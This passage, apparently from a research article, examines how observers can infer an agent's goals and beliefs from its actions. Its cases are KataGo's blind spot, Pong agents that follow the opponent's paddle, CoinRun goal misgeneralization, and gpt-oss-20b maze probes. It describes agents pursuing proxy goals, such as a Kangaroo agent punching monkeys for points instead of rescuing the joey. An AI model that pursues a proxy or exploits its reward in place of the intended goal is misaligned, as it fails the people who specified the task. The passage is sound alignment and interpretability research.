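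The search experiment is evidence against a stranger goal that fits both kinds of game, in which KataGo values winning but not ring-shaped groups. KataGo saved the group in eight of the ten positions when it had more visits, and extra search should not make an agent protect something it doesn't value. As further evidence, the network predicted wins in games that KataGo was about to lose, which is a mistake about the facts whatever KataGo's goal is.

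An observer who had only the moves of the ring games could not make these comparisons. He would see KataGo take a large lead early, keep it for most of the game, and then lose a group that a beginner could have saved. An agent would play the same way if it wanted to control as much of the board as possible for as long as possible and did not care about the final score. The few games that KataGo won would not help him much. Wang and colleagues examined ten of them. In four, the opponent had a chance to capture the ring and missed it. In the other six, KataGo's group escaped, but the moves that saved it were mostly ones that KataGo might have played anyway to finish a won game.

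The observer could allow for errors he hasn't thought of by giving a 1% chance to some unknown blind spot that makes an agent abandon these groups every time, even though it wants to win. Three lost rings would then favour indifference by only 12.5 to 1. After ten, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of wanting to win, because an indifferent agent would probably have saved at least one group by chance. But an agent that wanted to lose its rings would also abandon all ten. If the observer had initially thought that goal as likely as wanting to win, he would favour it by 100 to 1 however many ring games he watched. To rule that goal out, he would have to see what KataGo does with more search, or how it treats a group of another shape.

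## Atari agents that follow the wrong cue

Wang and colleagues had to train an opponent to discover KataGo's blind spot. Researchers found a hidden weakness in an agent that plays Pong, one of the simplest video games, by reading the agent's decision rule. Each player in Pong moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and wins a point when the other player misses. The first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

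The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded both heights every ten frames for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore tell how high the ball is from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be more reliable than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

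The researchers noticed this shortcut in agents built so that people can read their decisions. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as distance and velocity, and chooses its move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers then hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play, scores fell to the level of random play, both for the readable agents and for ordinary networks trained from pixels with PPO or DQN.

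Giving an agent a list of objects evidently does not prevent the shortcut, but removing the opponent from the list does. Agents trained on the shorter list could play whether or not the opponent was visible. They averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list, so the ball alone is enough to play well.

### An opponent that stands still

A missing paddle makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might itself hurt a network's play. A second test leaves everything visible and changes only how the opponent moves. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) describe in *HackAtari* how they built this test, along with about 50 variations of 16 Atari games. They could not edit the games' source code, so they overwrote the console's memory while a game was running.

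In Pong, two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting one has no effect, because the game restores it at the next step, but overwriting the other moves the paddle. The researchers' program compares the ball's last two positions to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is heading towards the agent, the program holds the opponent's paddle at the height where it hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the paddle moves normally again.

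The researchers trained PPO networks for 10 million frames and averaged the results of three training runs. They also trained C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns, to check that agents could learn the altered games. At least three people practised each original game and then played both versions. The table gives the average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original | Same networks, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original | People, changed game |
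|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
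| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

Making a game easier helps to tell a shortcut from a lack of skill. An unskilled agent should do at least as well in the easier game, while an agent that depends on a cue will do worse if the change removes the cue. In the altered Pong, the ball flies towards the agent as before, but the opponent starts moving late for the next shot. Networks trained on this version do slightly better than networks trained and tested on the original. Networks trained on the original win comfortably there but lose the altered game by more than 12 points. People score about the same in the altered game, so the networks' score would look normal to anyone who hadn't seen them play the original.

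Some rows of the table need a different explanation. Boxing with one arm is harder, and people do worse at it too. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even networks trained on the easier version score zero, because they never came across the reward for reaching the end during training. In ordinary Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but the readable agents show that agents learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because that earns more points. An observer who assumed the goal was to rescue the joey would count this as a mistake, although the agent is pursuing the reward it received.

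The human scores are also less reliable than they seem. People's scores in Freeway rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when all the cars were painted one colour, a change that doesn't make the road any easier to cross. Practice or chance probably explains this rise, and could explain some of the other improvements.

### Years of maps

Researchers have studied Pong agents for years with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found that as the ball approached, a strong agent attended to little except its own paddle, "not even the ball". *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) described one of its two agents as actively tracking the ball. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed agents through training on three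 custom versions of Pong. The agents first attended to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to their own, at about the time their play improved.

A map shows only that an input affects the agent's choice. For the agents that failed when the opponent disappeared, the maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reassuring because a competent player would be expected to use all three. But an agent whose map highlights the opponent might be aiming past it or using it to locate the ball. To tell which, someone has to move the opponent's paddle independently of the ball and see which one the agent follows.

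### Taking the paddle's height for the ball's

The altered Pong directly tests the three families of error model. Under the noise model, the agent errs more often when an error loses it less reward. Missing the ball loses a point in both versions, so an observer who fitted β to ordinary Pong would predict about as many misses in the altered game, and a score at least as high. If he lowered β to fit the defeats in the altered game, he would predict defeats in ordinary Pong too. Limited lookahead doesn't explain the difference either, because the ball takes equally long to reach the agent in both versions.

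Changing the colours in Freeway is an even cleaner test because the cars move exactly as before, so every Q-value is the same at every depth of search. Both models predict no change, but the networks' average score falls by almost 7 points.

A false-belief model can predict the failure in Pong. Suppose the agent plans well but takes the height of the opponent's paddle for the height of the ball:

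P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(b(s), a; g)), where b(s) is s with y_ball replaced by y_opponent

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and it reaches the agent's side at height 130. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball to about 130, and the agent also moves to about 130 and returns the shot. In the altered game, the opponent's paddle stays at 60, so the agent waits at 60 and misses by 70. It would still return a shot that stayed near 60. This may be why the networks lost by 12.6 points on average, whereas random play lost by 20.1.

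The replacement need not be total. A more general version gives the agent a weighted average of the two heights:

ŷ = w × y_opponent + (1 − w) × y_ball

With w at 0.5, the agent in the example waits at 95 and still misses. In ordinary Pong, it waits at about 130 whatever the value of w. An importance map that highlights both objects is consistent with every w between 0 and 1.

### Could an observer have chosen this model in advance?

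Records of ordinary play would hardly have helped to show which cue the agent was following. The correlation is 99.6%, so the ball's height accounts for all but 0.8% of the variation in the opponent's height (1 − 0.996²). An agent that followed the opponent would pick up the opponent's small delay, but a network that followed the ball and was slow to react would show a similar delay.

Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless suspected the shortcut before they saw the failure, because the decision tree showed it. For an ordinary network, an observer could list every object whose position closely follows the ball's, write a false-belief model for each, and alter the game so that the positions no longer move together. This is practical in Pong, which has three moving objects. It would not have revealed KataGo's misjudgement of rings, because nobody had thought to list the pattern that the network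 misreads. The paddle model also does not cover every change to Pong. When the opponent is invisible, y_opponent has no value on the screen, so the observer needs a further assumption about what the agent does instead.

Some agents contain a model of the game, which looks like a more direct way to find out what they believe. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that learn partly from experience generated by a learned world model, a network that predicts the next frame. All five played Pong about as well as their original developers had reported. The study then froze each world model and had a separate PPO policy play inside it. Representative failures included errors in whether objects were visible, how the ball moved, and how the game responded to actions.

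An observer who planned inside one of these models and treated the result as the agent's policy could therefore predict blunders that the agent doesn't make. The evidence is limited. It comes from one training run per agent and from inspection by eye, and the outside player may have steered the models into situations that the agents avoid. Still, a network's world model can contain errors that don't show in its play, and the method of Reddy and colleagues would look for those errors in the play, because it infers beliefs about dynamics from actions.

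### A coin that has moved

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong shortcut goal misalignment, as though the agent aimed to follow the other paddle. Under the observation model above, the shortcut is a mistake about where the ball is. The failure in CoinRun, a better-known example, can also be described as either a wrong goal or a mistaken belief.

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin, worth 10 points, was the only reward. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

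An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The real agents missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found a similarly small difference. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could simply reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

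Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward. Their formal definition is a form of inverse planning. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ (the whole sequence of states and actions): the agent is pursuing some reward R, or it is following a fixed policy without pursuing anything. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the first explanation fits better and the intended reward is low. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible R.

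The definition therefore needs an error model, P(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R takes the trajectory τ. They note that a popular choice is to make this probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), which applies random noise to whole trajectories. Under this model, running past a coin worth 10 points is very strong evidence that the agent does not want it. The model does not include false beliefs, so it cannot represent an agent that runs past the coin because it wants the coin but looks for it in the wrong place.

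They also mention a second choice for P(τ | R), the probability that training on R would produce an agent that takes this route, but they consider it too hard to compute. It would give a very different answer here, because the route would be equally likely under either goal. As long as the coin is always at the end, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end are the same in every training level, so training on either would produce the same agents.

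### Two descriptions of the same run

Let b(s) be the level with the coin moved to the right-hand end. An agent that wants the coin and always believes b(s) faces the same planning problem as an agent that wants to reach the end:

Q(b(s), a; coin) = Q(s, a; end)

For every action, the two descriptions predict the same probability, whatever β is, so watching more levels doesn't change the observer's prior odds between them. He can tell them apart only by specifying what produces the false belief and what would correct it. The table shows what each description then predicts.

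| Situation | The agent wants to reach the end | The agent wants the coin and expects it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is halfway along | runs past | runs past |
| The agent reaches the end and finds no coin | has no reason to leave | goes back, if it can revise the belief |
| The agent learns, without any reward, that coins can be elsewhere | still runs to the end | goes to the coin |

In the second situation, the standard agent in *CoinRun* stayed stuck, while an agent trained by another method turned back for the coin. This is some evidence for the first reading. But the standard agent had never seen the end of a level without a coin there during training, so it may just have had no useful response.

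The agent that turned back came close to the third situation. It had learned from ordinary levels with a method called ACE, then continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from those levels. This doesn't show which goal the standard agent had learned, because the two agents learned differently. A fairer experiment would take the finished standard agent, train only its perception on pictures of coins in many places, and leave the part that chooses its moves unchanged. If it then went to the coin, its original mistake came from perception, but if it still ran to the end, its choice of moves had probably never depended on where it saw the coin.

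More varied training prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere. Both experiments trained new agents, so they show how to get an agent that goes to the coin but leave open whether the old agent had the wrong goal or the wrong cue.

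PPO trains two parts together, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. According to Langosco and colleagues, the two parts learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor learned to move right, and further tests favoured this over the explanation that it heads for the wall. The critic learned to associate reward with a location. An observer who inferred the goal from the moves would therefore disagree with one who inferred it from the critic's predictions of reward about what the agent's goal was.

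CoinRun agents also make perceptual mistakes, which are much easier to interpret. *Understanding RL Vision* traced an agent's failures step by step and found one caused by an obstacle that was temporarily hidden from view. The network also sometimes "hallucinated" features that were not there. Failing because of a hidden obstacle gets the agent neither to the coin nor to the end of the level, so a false belief explains it better than a strange goal does. Running past the coin is ambiguous because it serves another plausible goal, reaching the end.

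For the same reason, Pong gives the observer more evidence. A ball that hits the middle of the paddle comes back flat, so the opponent can reach it easily. To win points, the agent has to hit the ball with the outer few pixels of its paddle. The strong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* did this well enough to beat the opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. If such an agent also relied on the opponent's paddle to find the ball, lining up the two paddles would be a poor description of its goal. The opponent's delay might produce some off-centre hits by accident, but a regular winning shot suggests that the agent is trying to score and has a bad way of finding the ball.

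In other cases, an observer can't identify a mistake without knowing the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so choosing the gem is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to reach the line.

In their last example, an agent earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward. It may have learned to value keys for themselves, or it may have acted as if keys were still scarce. To find out, an experimenter could train agents on levels where the ratio varies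 and is visible from the start. Agents that still gathered every surplus key would probably value keys themselves. The next section describes a language model that is also drawn to a useless key.

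## A language model in a grid world

The language model drawn to a useless key is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Language models learn to continue text. gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it can use more computation on some moves than on others. Two studies from 2026 had it move through mazes drawn as text. Neither study trained it on the mazes, so its goal comes from the instructions.

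In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew each maze with one symbol per square and told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At every step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned, and named one of four directions. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with wall densities from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no loops). Since nothing is hidden, a search program can identify the right moves.

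### Harder mazes, more mistakes

The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time in the largest. It made no mistakes in open rooms, but it got a third of its moves wrong in the densest mazes.

A noise model with a fixed β does not easily explain the higher error rate in larger mazes, because a wrong move adds as many steps to the path in a small maze as in a large one. Suppose one of the four moves is right, one leads back and adds two steps, and two run into a wall and add one step each. A Boltzmann agent would then need a β of about 4.3 to match the error rate in the smallest mazes and about 2.1 to match it in the largest. The model can more easily explain the effect of walls, because an open room often has two optimal moves and a corridor has only one.

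A fixed search depth doesn't fit well either. Accuracy fell with distance to the goal, up to about 20 steps, but among mazes of the same size and density, distance mattered only in the larger ones. A limit on the number of squares searched might fit better, because large, dense mazes have more dead ends. The obvious test is to let the model reason for longer, but Arghal and colleagues kept it on its "low" reasoning setting because it otherwise failed to finish on large, dense mazes, even with 10,000 tokens (pieces of words).

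They also rotated and mirrored the mazes, and swapped start and goal, without any significant change in average accuracy. This makes it less likely that the mistakes depend on incidental features of the layout. However, these tests would not reveal a habit of going right if the original mazes and their mirror images require a right turn equally often.

These results come from one small model in a toy setting. In informal trials where the researchers hid parts of the maze, a much stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also walked back towards known dead ends. The next section covers this kind of error over long tasks.

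### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues added a key to some mazes. Where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. They then removed the door and left the key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key.

That 75% should be compared with the rate expected from random slips. In an open room, if the key is in neither the agent's row nor its column, two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer to it. Random slips would therefore do so around 50% of the time, and more often where the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal. Wrong moves were also rare, at 2.8% of all moves.

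A third kind of maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This is better evidence of attraction, because taking the route with the key adds no steps and so isn't a mistake. The model might still favour that side for some other reason. Arghal and colleagues ran the same mazes without the key, but they report only how much the visited squares overlapped, not how often the model took the same route. The model succeeded slightly less often with the key (71.4%) than without it (75.5%), but with about a hundred pairs of runs, the difference could be chance.

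An observer using a Boltzmann model would conclude that the agent places a small value on keys, enough to favor a route with a key by about 2 to 1 over an otherwise equal one. The CoinRun researchers' chest-opening agents had earned reward through keys in training, but gpt-oss-20b was never rewarded for anything in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

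A simpler explanation may be that the model fetches the key because its instructions seem to require it. They include a paragraph on how keys and doors work, with an emphatic reminder to pick up the key before trying to open a door. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by deleting this paragraph in mazes without doors, or by keeping its rules but replacing the word "key" with a made-up one. If associations from training are the cause, the made-up word should weaken the model's attraction to the key, but deleting the paragraph should not.

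### Reading a map from the activations

An agent may also make a wrong move because it has the maze wrong. Instead of inferring such a false belief from the moves, Arghal and colleagues tried to read it from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for each token. They used probes, as the Sokoban researchers did:

1. They recorded the activations at a middle layer for the last three tokens before the reasoning begins.
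2. They trained a small neural network to take these activations and the coordinates of a square, and to answer whether the square is wall, open, agent, goal or outside the maze.
3. For a new maze, they asked the probe about every square and put the answers together into a map.
4. They placed the agent and the goal on the squares where the probe thought each most likely, and worked out the shortest routes on that map.
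5. They checked whether the move the model actually made lies on one of those routes.

If a move is wrong in the real maze but right on the decoded map, the model may have planned well from a false belief.

The decoded maps are blurry. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, compared with at most 39% for a linear probe. In a 7 by 7 maze enclosed by a wall, that wall fills 24 of the 49 squares whatever the layout, so a probe can label many squares correctly without any information about the particular maze. In the largest mazes, Arghal and colleagues decoded the agent's exact square 40% of the time and the goal's 20% of the time, though the guesses were on average less than two steps off. The probe's figures for those mazes imply that it labelled about 12 squares as "goal".

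A nonlinear probe can also learn to produce right answers by itself. The usual check, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is to train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which the probe can only memorise. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested nonlinear probes on object colour, with only about eight colours in total. The probes had the right colour among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models tested, but the control probes did as well or better every time.

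Arghal and colleagues report no such control for their maps, but they varied the size of a second decoder, which predicts the model's next ten moves from the same activations. The largest version was not consistently the best, so the decoder was probably not solving the mazes itself. Using activations from before the model's reasoning, their best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. The Sokoban network's plans could be decoded much further ahead.

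### Wrong moves that fit the decoded map

The table compares the model's moves with the best moves in the real maze and on the decoded map. The last column shows what share of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would be right on the decoded map.

| Mazes | Right in the real maze | Right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
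| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of wrong moves fit the decoded map, with each maze size weighted equally. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the model's failures comes from false beliefs about the maze. Such beliefs explain the smallest share of wrong moves in the densest mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes.

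The table also gives a reason to doubt the false-belief reading. If the model planned on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real maze, but they fit it worse in every row except density 0.4. Arghal and colleagues suggest that placing the agent and goal on a single square each discards the model's uncertainty about their positions. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But with more candidates, any move, even a random one, is more likely to count as correct.

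Wrong moves can fit the decoded map by chance. Suppose the model's mistakes are pure noise, unrelated to the probe's errors. In a corridor, a wrong turn is a turn back, so if the probe misplaces the agent or the goal badly enough to reverse the route in 40% of positions, 40% of the wrong turns will fit the decoded map even though the map caused none of them. A rate of 40% is realistic for the densest mazes, where the decoded map and the real one agree on only 57.6% of moves by the researchers' measure. The 37.4% in the table is no higher than this chance rate. The 88.4% at density 0.2 would be hard to get by chance, but only 5.5% of moves there were wrong.

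The paper doesn't report how often wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance, and it has no control with shuffled maps. Its closest check is the reverse comparison. Among moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61.1% were right on the real map in the largest mazes and 86.6% in the smallest. A better control would replace each wrong move with another wrong move, chosen at random from the same position, and count how many replacements fit the decoded map. If false beliefs explain the mistakes, the real mistakes should fit much more often than the replacements.

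### Splitting a mistake in two

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's belief as uncertain from the start. It records 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b over 200 runs in one 9 by 9 maze with a key and a locked door. Its probes assign a probability to every possible state, defined by the agent's square, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open.

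They inferred the agent's values from its moves, with a version of inverse reinforcement learning that looks one step ahead. Each state s has a value g(s) = θ · φ(s), where φ(s) is the model's average activation in that state and θ is a list of weights to fit. Write T(s, a) for the state that action a leads to. The probability of an action follows Boltzmann's formula:

P(a | s) = exp(β g(T(s, a))) / Σ exp(β g(T(s, a′)))

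The researchers fixed β at 1 and chose the θ that made the observed moves most probable. This is the standard noise model applied to a trained network, except that they fit the values of states directly instead of deriving them from a goal.

The regret of a move is how much less it is worth than the best move in that state. Okcu and colleagues average the regret over the decoded belief and split the result into two parts, R and I:

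R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[maxₐ′ g(T(s, a′))] − maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))]

E is the average over the states the agent might be in. R, the belief-action gap, is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given its belief. I, the value of information, is what the agent would gain by knowing its state before it chose.

For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.6 to being in one square and 0.4 to being in another. Going up is worth 5 in the first square and 2 in the second, while going right is worth 1 and 4. On average, going up is worth 3.8 and going right 2.2. An agent that knew its square would get 4.6 on average. If the agent goes right, R is 1.6 (3.8 minus 2.2) and I is 0.8 (4.6 minus 3.8). A false or uncertain belief can explain I but not R.

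Okcu and colleagues measured both quantities twice, first making the model name a move without any reasoning and then letting it reason as usual.

| Decisions | R before reasoning | R after | I before | I after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| The 2,465 where every probe is correct | 0.514 | 0.288 | 0.163 | 0.266 |
| The 762 in states new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

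Across all decisions, the belief-action gap accounts for 69% of the regret before reasoning (0.467 of 0.681) and 46% after (0.268 of 0.582). The gap is no smaller when every probe gives the correct state, which suggests that the model often has the correct information about the state but still chooses a suboptimal move.

### How much of the gap is real

Some of the apparent improvement from reasoning may come from the probes, which are much less precise after it. On new states, they found the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. A less certain belief lowers R and raises I even if the agent doesn't change. In the example above, a more certain belief of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same move to the right an R of 3.4 and an I of 0.2. When Okcu and colleagues instead asked the model direct questions about the maze partway through its reasoning, its answers became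 slightly more certain around the point where it settled on a move.

The subset where every probe is correct also overlaps heavily with the probes' training data. If the probes find the exact square in only 13.1% of decisions in new states, at most about 100 of the 2,465 decisions in the subset can come from new states. In nearly all the rest, the probes had been trained on the correct answer for the same state.

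Boltzmann's formula also implies a gap. Suppose the agent knows its state and the best action is worth 0.8 more than each of the other three. With β at 1, it takes one of the others 57% of the time and loses 0.8 each time, for an average R of 0.46. Okcu and colleagues measured about the same R for the language model before reasoning. The size of R alone therefore can't show that the language model departs from Boltzmann's noise model.

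The noise model does fail at prediction. On states held out from the fitting, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the language model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. In a separate test, in a four-room maze, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model first to the agent's own moves and then to a planner's optimal moves, using the same activations. Accuracy was 45.4% for the agent's moves and 96.0% for the optimal ones. The activations evidently contain enough information to rank the moves almost perfectly, though this doesn't mean that the language model itself computes the ranking.

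An observer would probably have done better by assuming that the agent wants to reach the goal. The model's preferred move was optimal at 76.7% of the points where Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning and asked for a move. Some positions have two optimal moves, so a perfect planner would predict the model's choice slightly less often than that. Still, the fitted values apparently lost much of the information about the goal, which the instructions stated openly.

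### Moves that contradict the model's own answers

The clearest mistakes that no false belief explains occurred in only three decisions. Each time, the model walked into a wall, but when asked separately about the same position, it correctly answered that this direction was blocked. In another 15 positions, the model's answers about neighbouring walls were right in every direction, while the probes applied before reasoning were right 73.3% of the time for walls on the left and 80.0% for walls below. Some of the errors on decoded maps must therefore come from the probe. But asking about a wall draws the model's attention to it, so the model may give a correct answer that played no part in its original choice.

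Okcu and colleagues also followed the model's reasoning sentence by sentence in 46 decisions, checking its preferred move and its answers to six questions about the current state. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In 161 of the changes, the model went from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers were right before and after. Those 66 changes were therefore not caused by a mistake about the nearby walls, the key or the door. However, the questions don't cover the whole route, so a mistake further along it would not have shown up.

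The same counts pose a problem for the limited-lookahead model. The preferred move changed from suboptimal to optimal 182 times, only slightly more often than it changed from optimal to suboptimal. Extra reasoning often seems to make the answer worse for a while, and an observer who treated the length of the reasoning as a planning budget would have to allow for that.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, call a similar failure the knowing-doing gap. They had Gemma2 27B, a Google model, play a game with several buttons. Each button gives a different average reward, with random variation, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. A standard algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, then presses the highest-scoring button. The researchers asked the model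 to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them.

The model's calculation gave the highest score to the right button in 87% of cases. Yet the model often pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, which Schmied and colleagues call the greedy action. Of all presses, 58.1% were correct calculations followed by the greedy button, 21.6% by the right button, and 10.6% by another button. These add up to 90.3%, slightly more than the 87% Schmied and colleagues state. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed the right button about 24% of the time and the greedy one about 64% of the time.

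An observer who saw only the presses would infer that the model was impatient or looked only one press ahead. The written calculation makes both less likely, because it already took later presses into account. The model seems to have trouble specifically with trying new buttons. When the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, it came close to the algorithm's performance. But the algorithm is an imperfect standard in so short a game. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma2 models lost less reward over 50 presses than the algorithm did, so some of the greedy presses may not have been mistakes.

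### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues show that the model's moves depend heavily on its written reasoning. They combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally chosen with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen in that maze. The effect was nearly as strong when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning.

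The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added one sentence claiming that its second-favourite move was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Within one passage of reasoning, an early mistake can persist and affect the model's move. Between moves, however, the model in this experiment received no record of its earlier steps, and it chose its words partly at random. A second visit to the same square is therefore a fresh attempt, and the model may well get it right. Boltzmann's formula, which treats errors as independent, fits this setup better than it fits the chess network, which always repeats its mistake. An agent that can see its earlier reasoning would also be more likely to repeat its mistakes.

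Changing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations of the last 12 tokens of reasoning. The model switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations of those tokens at one layer with activations from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

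Arghal and colleagues had similar trouble. They replaced activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was right. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer at once did change it, but, according to their main account, only at the tokens that draw the maze or at the token just before the answer. They decoded the pre-reasoning map from other tokens, so that map may be a by-product that the model's later reasoning doesn't use, since the reasoning can use the drawing of the maze directly. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing the plan that a probe had found often redirected the boxes.

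### What a decoded belief would do for the observer

In a small example, a maze has the goal to the right of a junction and a useless key to the left. Turning away from the object the agent wants loses two steps, and β is 2. If the agent turns left, then calculated on the real maze, the turn is evidence that it wants the key rather than the goal by a factor of e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

Suppose the decoded map puts both the key and the goal on the left. If the agent always acts on that map, a left turn is equally likely under either goal, so the observer learns nothing from it. Now suppose the agent acts on the decoded map with probability 0.4 and otherwise acts on the real maze, where only the key is on the left. An agent that wants the goal then turns left with probability 0.4 × 0.982 + 0.6 × 0.018, or about 0.40, while an agent that wants the key does so with probability 0.98. A left turn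 therefore favours the key by about 2.4 to 1.

The inferred goal therefore depends on how likely the agent is to use the map that the probe finds, and neither study measures this. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the activations to move only the goal on the decoded map, leave the maze drawing unchanged, and see whether the agent walks to the new location.

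## Language-model agents on long tasks

In the maze studies, a language model only had to choose the next step. An agent that works on software for several hours reads files, runs programs and acts on the results. Its earlier output usually stays in its context, the text that the model receives before each step, so a mistake in the first ten minutes can affect the rest of the work. If errors were independent noise, the chance of an error at each step would not depend on earlier errors.

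### A half-life for agents

The best-known measurements of how agents perform on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, mostly on software problems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

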